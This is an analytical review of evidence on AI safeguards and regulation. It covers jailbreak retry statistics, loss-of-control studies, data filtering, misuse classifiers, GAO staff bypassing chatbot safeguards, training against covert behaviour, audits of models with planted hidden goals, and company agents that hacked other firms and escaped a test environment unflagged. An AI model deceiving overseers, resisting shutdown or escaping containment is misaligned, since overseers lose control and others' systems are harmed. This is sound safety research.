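Test results and real use differ partly because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 20% of test requests when testers try each one once. It may always answer a fifth of the requests and never answer the others, so repeating a request doesn't help. Or it may have a 20% chance of answering any request each time, so someone who tries 20 times will succeed about 99% of the time. A single-try test gives the same score in both cases, but in the second the model offers almost no protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

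Chouldechova and colleagues found that a score can depend heavily on the number of tries. They tested an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on the set of 160 requests without disguising any of them. With 50 tries at each, the model gave at least one reply that the grader counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that tried each request once had reported 31%. The studies used different graders, and many of the requests were fairly harmless, so these figures are weak evidence about serious misuse.

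Attackers also learn which approaches work. If a test includes five kinds of attack, and a safeguard blocks four completely but the fifth succeeds half the time, the average success rate across the five is 10%. Once people share the fifth approach, attackers who use it will succeed 50% of the time. Developers should therefore report the success rate for the most effective attack as well as the average.

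The problem gets worse when developers use the same test repeatedly. They fix the failures it reveals, so the score improves even if the safeguard is no better against anything else. Bean and colleagues warn that popular benchmarks lose value this way even when developers act in good faith. Keeping some test questions secret helps, but they also become outdated as attackers change their approach.

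Red-teaming in which testers adapt to the safeguard, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, avoids much of this problem if the developer brings in new testers after each major change. It still won't show what thousands of people could discover together after release, so the result is best treated as a minimum estimate of how vulnerable the model is.

Fixed tests can also understate protection because they usually leave out account bans and investigations. Whether these measures make up for an attacker's ability to adapt depends on how quickly the company notices the attack and how easily the attacker can open another account.

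### Evidence about loss of control

Test results are also hard to generalise to real use in research on whether AI systems might escape human control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They assessed the evidence that a risk exists, but not whether any safety measure reduces it.

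Three authors independently scored each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on construct validity, external validity and content validity (how fully a test covers the property). The majority view usually decided the score. A study with any "insufficient" score counted as speculative. Among the rest, a study with at least two "reasonable" scores could make a property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on its findings. The others could only make it "weakly" plausible or implausible. The team then combined the studies of each property and checked how stricter or more generous scoring would change the results.

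| Property | Overall judgement | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (pursuing goals independently) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (creating and maintaining copies of itself) | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
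| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards are set) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
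| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. "Weakly plausible" means some evidence supports the property but has serious limitations.

No study had high external validity. The team made 25 assessments, because some studies covered several properties, and rated external validity "proceed with caution" in 24 and "insufficient" in one. Many of the experiments used artificial scenarios. In one, the model could keep pursuing its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may have been solving a puzzle rather than trying to preserve itself.

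The scoring was fairly subjective. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and two agreed on nearly all the rest. But 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was only fair on one standard measure that allows for this, but substantial on another designed for such lopsided ratings.

The rules also don't require high external validity for the strongest labels, so a study with reasonable construct and content validity can make a property "highly plausible" even if its results may not apply outside the laboratory. One study of situational awareness received the equivalent negative label this way.

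The review is also somewhat out of date. Its search ended in August 2025, and the later reports of models recognising tests give good reason to doubt its verdict on situational awareness. The team chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. Even so, the review gave the evidence no positive label stronger than "weakly plausible".

Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity in tests for the most dangerous properties. The most realistic test of autonomous replication, for instance, would let a capable system try to copy itself onto other people's computers. Nobody should run that test, so strong evidence may be missing because researchers can't safely collect it, rather than because AI systems lack the ability.

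The argument that a better test would be too dangerous is convincing for replication but much less so for persuasion or reward hacking, which researchers can study during ordinary use with suitable safeguards. It also gives no evidence that a dangerous ability exists. If regulators accepted weaker evidence whenever someone made this argument, they would have trouble telling real risks from imagined ones.

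Some safety measures are easier to test under realistic conditions than the risks they address. Researchers can't release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it spreads, but they can build an isolated network with imitation outside servers and test whether a sandbox stops the system from reaching them. They can also have human experts attack the sandbox, since finding a weakness in it doesn't require a dangerous AI system. These tests can reveal weaknesses in the sandbox, but they can't show that a more capable system would fail to find others.

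## Evidence on technical safeguards

Developers can easily run the same model with and without a safeguard, but Bengio and colleagues list "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are" in real use among the main challenges for governments. In their summary table, they describe content filters as "very effective" and unlearning algorithms, which train a model to suppress something it has learned, as sometimes "non-robust", but they give no effect sizes. Clymer and colleagues call existing tests of misuse safeguards a "patchwork of evidence".

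GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reviewed five current practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026). Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, then train the model further, for example to refuse harmful requests. Once the model is in use, they monitor users and control who gets access. They also run tests before release, which help them choose safeguards but don't block misuse by themselves.

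### Removing dangerous material before training

A language model trained without any virology texts should be poor at teaching virology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training models from scratch with and without documents relevant to biological weapons. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, so they weren't testing a commercial product of their own.

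All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The strict filter removed every flagged document, or about one in 12 documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a small classifier to check the documents flagged in the final stage and restored some of them. This two-step filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

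O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of harmless multiple-choice questions that experts had written on topics related to biological weapons. The original test was a poor measure of knowledge because always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team had trained its unfiltered model only until it scored 50%, so a filtered model could have come close to that score by learning to pick the longest answer, without learning any biology. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

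The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking lowered scores on that version more than filtering did. Circuit breaking is a safeguard that retrains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text.

Filtering had little effect on scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading. However, the team left virology and medical genomics out of its check on ordinary biology, because these subjects overlap with the material it had removed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much doctors and virologists, who are most likely to miss that knowledge, would lose.

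Filtering had its biggest advantage when the researchers tried to undo the safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on text of their choice. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

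The researchers' attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could go further. O'Brien and colleagues expect good documents to be harder to obtain than computing time. Even the fairly harmless documents and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. But nobody knows how large or how good a dangerous collection would have to be.

Filtering training data doesn't help when someone gives the model the missing information. Filtered models did well when researchers showed them summaries of biology papers and asked questions that the summaries answered. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summaries defeated every safeguard in the study. This weakness is a concern for AI agents that can search the web. It matters less for the many experts who could find and understand the same papers without a model than for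 novices, many of whom couldn't.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which other researchers filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The reason may be that explaining how to grow a virus requires specific knowledge, while being rude doesn't. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but the experiments didn't test it directly.

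### Whether filtering works on larger models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were much smaller than frontier models and not especially capable for their size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. They tried to keep models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because their largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show dangerous abilities.

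One study compared removing whole documents from training data with removing individual tokens, which lets a developer keep a biology article and remove only its medical passages. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, and their scores in other subjects didn't noticeably fall. Refusal training also worked better on the token-filtered models than on unfiltered ones, which was surprising because a model might need to know something about a subject to recognise which questions to refuse.

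Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. If the ratio stayed at 7,000, a model trained with 10^26 operations would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10^22. That is a large reduction, but a model at that level would still contain some medical knowledge. Nobody has established how much weapons knowledge a model needs to be able to help an attacker. The calculation also extrapolates to a model far larger than any in the experiment.

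*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) optimistically states that work on training data "can build strong safeguards into AI systems". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists more unknowns. Filtering training data may work less well in other languages, and models might acquire a dangerous skill from documents that each look harmless. Knowledge of computer hacking is especially difficult to filter out because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Companies often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes their results hard to compare.

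Both experiments measured the knowledge in the models, which is a proxy for what people could do with them. The natural next step is an uplift trial that gives some novices a filtered model and others an unfiltered but otherwise matched one. Using matched models would isolate the effect of filtering unusually well, but the unfiltered model would have to be capable enough to help novices.

### Refusal training and misuse filters

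Most developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. They often strengthen this with adversarial training, in which they collect jailbreaks that work and train the model to resist them. This method has a weakness because developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it. According to Bengio and colleagues, one public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Most current models resist well-known tricks such as writing the request in Morse code, but people keep finding new ones.

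Developers' own figures suggest that models have become more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Bengio and colleagues plotted the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts, which fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained high. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.

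These figures don't isolate the effect of any one safeguard, because they compare older models with newer ones that differ in many ways. Anthropic's published tests of its misuse classifiers isolate the effect better, because they compare the same model with and without the filter. In 2025 the company reported that its classifiers stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on the unprotected model and caused few extra refusals of ordinary requests. But an AI model had written those jailbreaks, and people may attack differently. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, a few participants eventually got past the classifiers. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford write that even defences of this kind "fall to cheap-to-find jailbreaks".

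Anthropic's small planning study is still the evidence closest to a real outcome. In it, people using the model with safeguards did not clearly do better than people using only the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its expert testers need to find a general way past a model's safeguards. This time has grown from minutes to hours for some newer models. It is a more useful measure than a refusal rate because it accounts for attackers who keep trying. It can also be used in a safety case to estimate how much the safeguards delay an attacker.

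However, the experts' time shows only how long a jailbreak takes to discover, not how long it takes to use. If a tester needs ten hours and then posts the method online, the next attacker may need only ten minutes. The ten hours would protect the public only if the developer usually fixed jailbreaks before they spread, so evaluators should also record how long each jailbreak keeps working after someone first uses it. The institute's testers are also more skilled than most attackers, so their times don't show how long a novice would take.

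### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four chatbots without telling the companies that make them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports the results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Staff tested each chatbot once, asking two about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two about attacks on the electricity grid.

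The chatbots' safeguards responded in every test, for example by refusing, deleting information or suspending an account. GAO's staff bypassed them each time with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible.

This is good evidence that people using common techniques could get past the safeguards on all four products at that time, but weak evidence of how often they would succeed. If the four tests were a random sample of similar attempts, four successes out of four would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 47%. The tests also can't show which company has the best safeguards, because each product was tested on only one scenario. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT,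 Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

GAO's test had no comparison group. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, and argues that the danger is that the chatbots combined it in hours instead of weeks or months. That may well be right, but the time saved is an estimate, because nobody gave the same task to staff with only a search engine. GAO also didn't test versions without safeguards, which would have shown how much the safeguards slowed its staff down.

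One company's account of the tests shows how a refusal rate can mislead. FedScoop reports that GAO submitted more than 300 prompts, and that the company counted a third as getting harmless answers, a third as refused and a third as steered towards something less harmful. By the company's count, its safeguards handled nearly every prompt well, yet GAO still obtained a plan. Attackers need answers that together make a workable plan, and a count of individual refusals doesn't measure whether they got one.

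All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. GAO could check this by repeating the tests on current versions, with several testers for each product who had not seen the earlier results.

### Monitoring accounts and limiting access

Most filters look at one exchange or conversation, so an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and ask them separately. A company that monitors whole accounts is more likely to notice the pattern. It can also limit access, for instance by offering a model's most dangerous abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, treats these as two kinds of safeguard, one that detects harmful use and intervenes, and one that governs who can use a model.

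Both could plausibly prevent harm, but it is difficult to find out how much. A company can count the accounts it closes, which shows that it is enforcing its rules. But 1,000 closed accounts could belong to 1,000 people who gave up or to 100 people who each opened ten. In GAO's tests, staff managed to get round account suspension, among other responses. Bengio and colleagues point out that bans can hinder useful safety research, because a researcher who tests a model's limits may look like an attacker.

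A company could learn more about whether identity checks work by introducing them gradually. It could require them for advanced biology questions in some randomly chosen regions first, and compare how many dangerous requests get a useful answer there and in the regions without checks. Some users would lie about their region, so the company would have to look for users suddenly moving from one group to the other.

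Open models limit what these safeguards can achieve. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, they trail the best closed models by less than a year. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January, people may be able to download an open model with a similar ability by December and use it without an account that anyone could monitor. Access limits would then mainly delay misuse. The delay could still be useful if, for example, software companies used it to fix weaknesses that the new model could exploit. The gap might also be longer for dangerous abilities than for general test scores, particularly if the makers of open models filter their training data.

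### Covert behaviour and hidden faults

Other safeguards address harm that the model might cause on its own. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In a wide range of test situations, the models acted covertly much less often after the training than before, though they still did so sometimes.

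The researchers also checked whether the models had simply become better at spotting tests. They found that the trained models recognised tests more often, and that recognising a test made covert behaviour less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training reduces covert behaviour from 10% to 1% of all test runs, but only from 12% to 4% of the runs where the model shows no sign of recognising the test. The training would then seem to have removed 90% of the behaviour overall, but at most two-thirds of it where the model appeared to take the situation as real.

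Researchers can't count failures they don't know how to find. In an auditing game, one team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The planted fault works like a positive control. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued an unintended goal. The teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. This is useful evidence for outside evaluators who can usually only talk to a model, although with so few teams, differences in skill may also have affected the result.

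A later game run by the UK AI Security Institute also tested for false alarms, by mixing models that hid their abilities with ordinary ones. The auditors couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Neither game shows how well auditors would find a fault that arose by accident. Such a fault might be easier to find than one a skilled team had tried to conceal, or it might be harder because nobody would know there was anything to look for.

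### Replies to users in distress

Some harms are common enough to study in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had changed how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Clinicians compared replies from an older and a newer model, and judged fewer of the newer model's replies inappropriate.

Clinical judgement is a better proxy than an automated score, but clinicians are still judging the reply, not whether the person felt better, called a friend or sought help. A more cautious reply might put some people off talking to anyone. The newer model also differed from the older one in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changes.

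Companies could collect better evidence here because many people in distress use chatbots. A company could introduce the next change to randomly chosen accounts first, as it would with an extra filter. With users' consent and an ethics board's approval, it could ask users of both versions a few weeks later how they were and whether they had sought help. The main difficulty may be that people who are doing badly are less likely to answer, which would make both versions look better than they are.

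### Safeguards that were not switched on

A harmful incident counts as evidence against a safeguard only if the safeguard was running. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during internal tests. Gioino (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that protect its public versions when they hacked three companies.

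These incidents therefore don't show whether the missing classifiers would have prevented the attacks. To find out, the companies could rerun the same tasks on an isolated network with the classifiers on and off, as *Replication of Agentic Security Events* did with other incidents.

OpenAI's incident also involved safeguards that did fail. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to contain them, and the company's monitoring didn't flag what they were doing. What a company should do next depends on whether a safeguard failed or was off. If its monitor missed the attack, it needs a better one, but if nobody had turned the classifiers on, it needs a rule about when staff may leave them off.

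There can be good reasons to leave them off, as in the uplift trials. But this removes one layer of protection when the model may be at its most dangerous, so the remaining layers, such as the isolated network, have to be stronger than usual.

How much of an AI agent's work a monitor covers can matter as much as how well it detects dangerous actions. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions while it is running, and it runs during 95% of the agent's work. If dangerous actions were spread evenly, it would catch about 86% of them. But if half of them happened in the unmonitored 5%, perhaps because the company tests hacking skills there, it would catch only 45%. A company that reported only the 90% figure would overstate the protection the monitor provides.

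Outsiders can rarely check which models and uses a company's safeguards cover. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", Gioino reports. Chan thought missing safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name a specific case. He also suspected that companies' published tests don't represent how they use the models internally.

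The problem may grow, because companies increasingly use new models for their own research before releasing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". Data filtering has an advantage here, because staff can't switch it off and the model lacks the filtered information wherever it runs. Filtering doesn't help with hacking, because companies want their models to have that knowledge.

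### How the safeguards compare

The table sorts the safeguards by the best evidence for each. None of the studies described here compared real attacks, injuries or other harm with and without a safeguard, so there is nothing to list under outcomes.

| Level of evidence | Safeguard | Best comparison | Who measured it | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown on outcomes | None | | | |
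| Shown on proxies | Filtering training data | Matched models with and without filtering | O'Brien and colleagues; Rathi and Radford | Whether attackers achieve less, and whether it works on frontier models |
| Shown on proxies | Misuse classifiers | Same model with and without classifiers | Anthropic | Whether the benefit holds in a larger, independent trial |
| Shown on proxies | Refusal and adversarial training | Older and newer models under attack | Developers | How much of the improvement comes from the training |
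| Shown on proxies | Training against covert behaviour | Same models before and after training | OpenAI and Apollo Research | How much of the improvement carries over to real use |
| Shown on proxies | Audits for hidden faults | Models with planted faults | Anthropic; UK AI Security Institute | Whether auditors find faults that arise by accident |
| Shown on proxies | Changed replies to users in distress | Clinicians' ratings of older and newer models | OpenAI | Whether users are better off |
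| Plausible only | Account monitoring | Counts of closed accounts, with no comparison group | Companies | How many banned users give up |
| Plausible only | Access limits | None | | How many attackers use another model instead |

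## Evidence on company rules, outside evaluations and regulation

An audit or a law works by changing what people do, whereas a filter acts directly on a model's replies. An outside evaluation reduces harm only if it leads a company to change something and that change prevents harm. Researchers have some evidence about whether companies make changes in response to evaluations, but very little about whether those changes prevent harm.

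### Whether companies act on outside findings

Government institutes, academics and independent groups regularly publish tests of frontier models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) looks for signs that companies respond to these tests. It collects 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and sorts their findings.

| Findings | Number |
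|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific, publicly documented company response | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

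A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. By that standard, 86% of the significant-risk findings had no response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

These figures are good evidence that companies rarely show the public how they respond to findings, but much weaker evidence of how they actually respond. A company may fix a weakness quietly because describing the fix would help attackers look for a variation. It may fix the problem in a general update without crediting the report, or it may already have withdrawn the model. On their own, the figures are compatible with companies acting on anything from 14% to 100% of the significant-risk findings. The share of problems that companies fixed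 because of an evaluation could be lower than 14%, since they might have fixed some of the 25 anyway.

Missing records are just as hard to interpret in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 models from nine leading developers. Only 31 models had a published safety result that readers could match to the model, and nine of those had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

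To learn whether evaluations change what companies do, researchers need to know how often companies fix problems that nobody has reported to them. Suppose evaluators find 100 moderately serious weaknesses. They report a random 50 immediately, withhold the other 50 for two months, and then retest all 100. If companies have fixed 30 of the reported weaknesses and 18 of the unreported ones, reporting raised the share fixed by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 43 points. Evaluators shouldn't withhold anything dangerous, so this design suits only milder findings.

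Retesting also requires access, which companies often don't give. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. Companies don't have to act on what such testers find, either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document each correction and the reasons for it, and that outside verifiers then retest the system and check whether the correction caused new problems. This would make it much easier to interpret a company's lack of response.

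Evaluators can learn more through an embedded assessment, in which they work inside a company with employee-like access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first one at a frontier developer in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). An evaluator with this access could see whether staff opened a ticket after receiving a report, what they changed, and whether they had already planned the change.

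### What experts expect from audits

Expert opinion of outside audits is much more positive than the public record. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. The table shows how agreement on some of the measures varied across the four risks.

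| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedures | 63–83% |
| Filters on requests and replies | 51–84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

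The survey is consistent with the Belfer Center study because the experts rated an ideal version of each measure. The researchers told them to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well, and competent regulators oversaw it. Most of the evaluations in the Belfer Center study had none of these advantages. An audit could therefore work well under the survey's conditions but achieve little today.

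The survey also does little to show whether the experts can tell good measures from bad ones. The researchers chose measures that already had a plausible link to lower risk, and many had support from other experts. At least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Including a few measures known to have failed in other industries would have tested the experts' judgement better. Experts from AI companies made up only 8% of the sample, although they may know most about how companies would carry out the measures.

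The experts' ratings don't match the strength of the evidence either. Incident reporting scored higher than filters, although developers can test a filter by comparing a model with and without it, and no comparable test of incident reporting exists. The experts may still be right, because reports could help with many kinds of harm that a filter can't detect. Their agreement is a reason to test incident reporting early, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how much harm the reports would prevent.

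### Companies named in an audit

One of the few studies with a comparison group concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products and, for comparison, tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

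All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini reported that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still performed poorly, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% respectively for the same group.

This is fairly strong evidence that public naming changed what the companies did. Ordinary progress could hardly have produced such large improvements at all three named companies in a few months while Amazon's product misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women. But the study isn't a full difference-in-differences comparison, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. Those two products may also have been improving from an even worse start. The named companies also weren't a random sample, so they may have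 been more willing or able to fix the problem.

*Saving Face* (2020), a later audit that used photographs of celebrities, helps with both doubts. By then, auditors had publicly named Amazon, previously a comparison company, and Amazon had then updated its product. This makes it less likely that the first three companies were special. For both Amazon and Microsoft, differences between groups were smaller in gender classification, the task on which auditors had already tested them, than in the other tasks in the audit.

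*Saving Face* also suggests that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors test. This matters because guessing gender is a proxy for the harms that worry people most, such as police arresting the wrong person after a false match. Matching a face to a name is a different task, so systems could get better at guessing gender without reducing that danger. None of these studies counted wrongful arrests or other injuries.

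AI companies could respond to a published jailbreak by blocking only that exact method. Evaluators can check for this by publishing one set of attacks and keeping a second, similar set secret. If a company's next model resists only the published set, the audit has changed the company's behaviour without making the model much safer.

### New York's law on hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, which covers software employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software every year for racial and gender bias. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that they use such software.

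Few employers seem to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months or so, and described how hard it was to locate them. The larger number doesn't necessarily mean compliance improved, because the teams searched in different ways.

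Even the 18 out of 391 isn't a compliance rate. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might not use such software. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who studies hiring software, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that this discretion explained the low numbers.

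The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticised how the city handled complaints and found that its reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. The law is a weakly enforced disclosure rule, so its poor record doesn't show that compulsory audits in general don't work.

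An employer that publishes an audit may still discriminate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. If a fair program ranks the applicants and a biased manager then chooses among them, an audit of the program alone would miss the manager's bias.

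To measure whether applicants get fair treatment, researchers could send employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race or sex, and count the invitations to interview. None of the studies of the New York law did this. They measured whether employers published documents, which is only indirectly related to fair treatment.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

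Researchers studying frontier developers' safety frameworks have mostly examined what the documents contain. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it is willing to accept. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

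In the version revised in April 2026, the scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. No company gives a number for the maximum risk it will impose on society, and almost none have a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of.

These scores describe the text of a framework, not what a company does. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Another company might take precautions that it has never written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these problems and disclose that they helped G42, the company with the third-highest score, write its framework.

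They suggest that closing the gap between the median and 54% could make AI substantially safer if better frameworks are associated with lower risk, but they don't test that assumption. To test the first part of the assumption, researchers could list every checkable promise in the twelve frameworks and record which ones each company kept over the next two years. If companies with higher scores didn't keep more of their promises, the scores would be of little use to a regulator.

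Companies can also change a promise before it constrains them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The seven experts on the index's review panel said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

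The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of its 37 indicators is whether companies endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. The overall grades therefore partly reflect its views. But anyone can check whether a pledge has changed by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. The changes are good evidence that a voluntary pledge to pause may not hold when it becomes hard to keep. They are weaker evidence about easier commitments, such as testing models for hacking ability before release, which companies may keep because they would do these things anyway.

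The index also notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The deadlines probably had some influence, but the companies were also building more dangerous models and facing more public criticism. They all faced similar deadlines, so there is no comparison group to separate these causes.

### What evidence the new rules require

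Two sets of legal rules and one voluntary agreement now cover many of these frameworks.

| Rule | What a company has to provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Tests of its models and safeguards, and reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable | A comparison of real harm with and without the safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, including how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards | A minimum standard of effectiveness |
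| US accord of September 2026 | An outside auditor and internal safety standards | A date for finishing the audit, and penalties |

The EU Code is the most demanding on methods. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise that their tests will be internally and externally valid and reproducible. They also have to examine whether their safeguards work as planned and whether someone could get round them. The requirements are sensible, but a developer can meet them with laboratory tests, so most of the resulting evidence will concern proxies.

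SB 53 leaves more to the company. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, and according to Stelling and colleagues they face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own commitments. The fines give developers a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found more phrases such as "as appropriate" in several leading frameworks than a year earlier. The law probably didn't cause this, because they assessed versions from October 2025 or before, and the governor signed the law only in late September. Researchers could repeat the comparison now that the law is in force.

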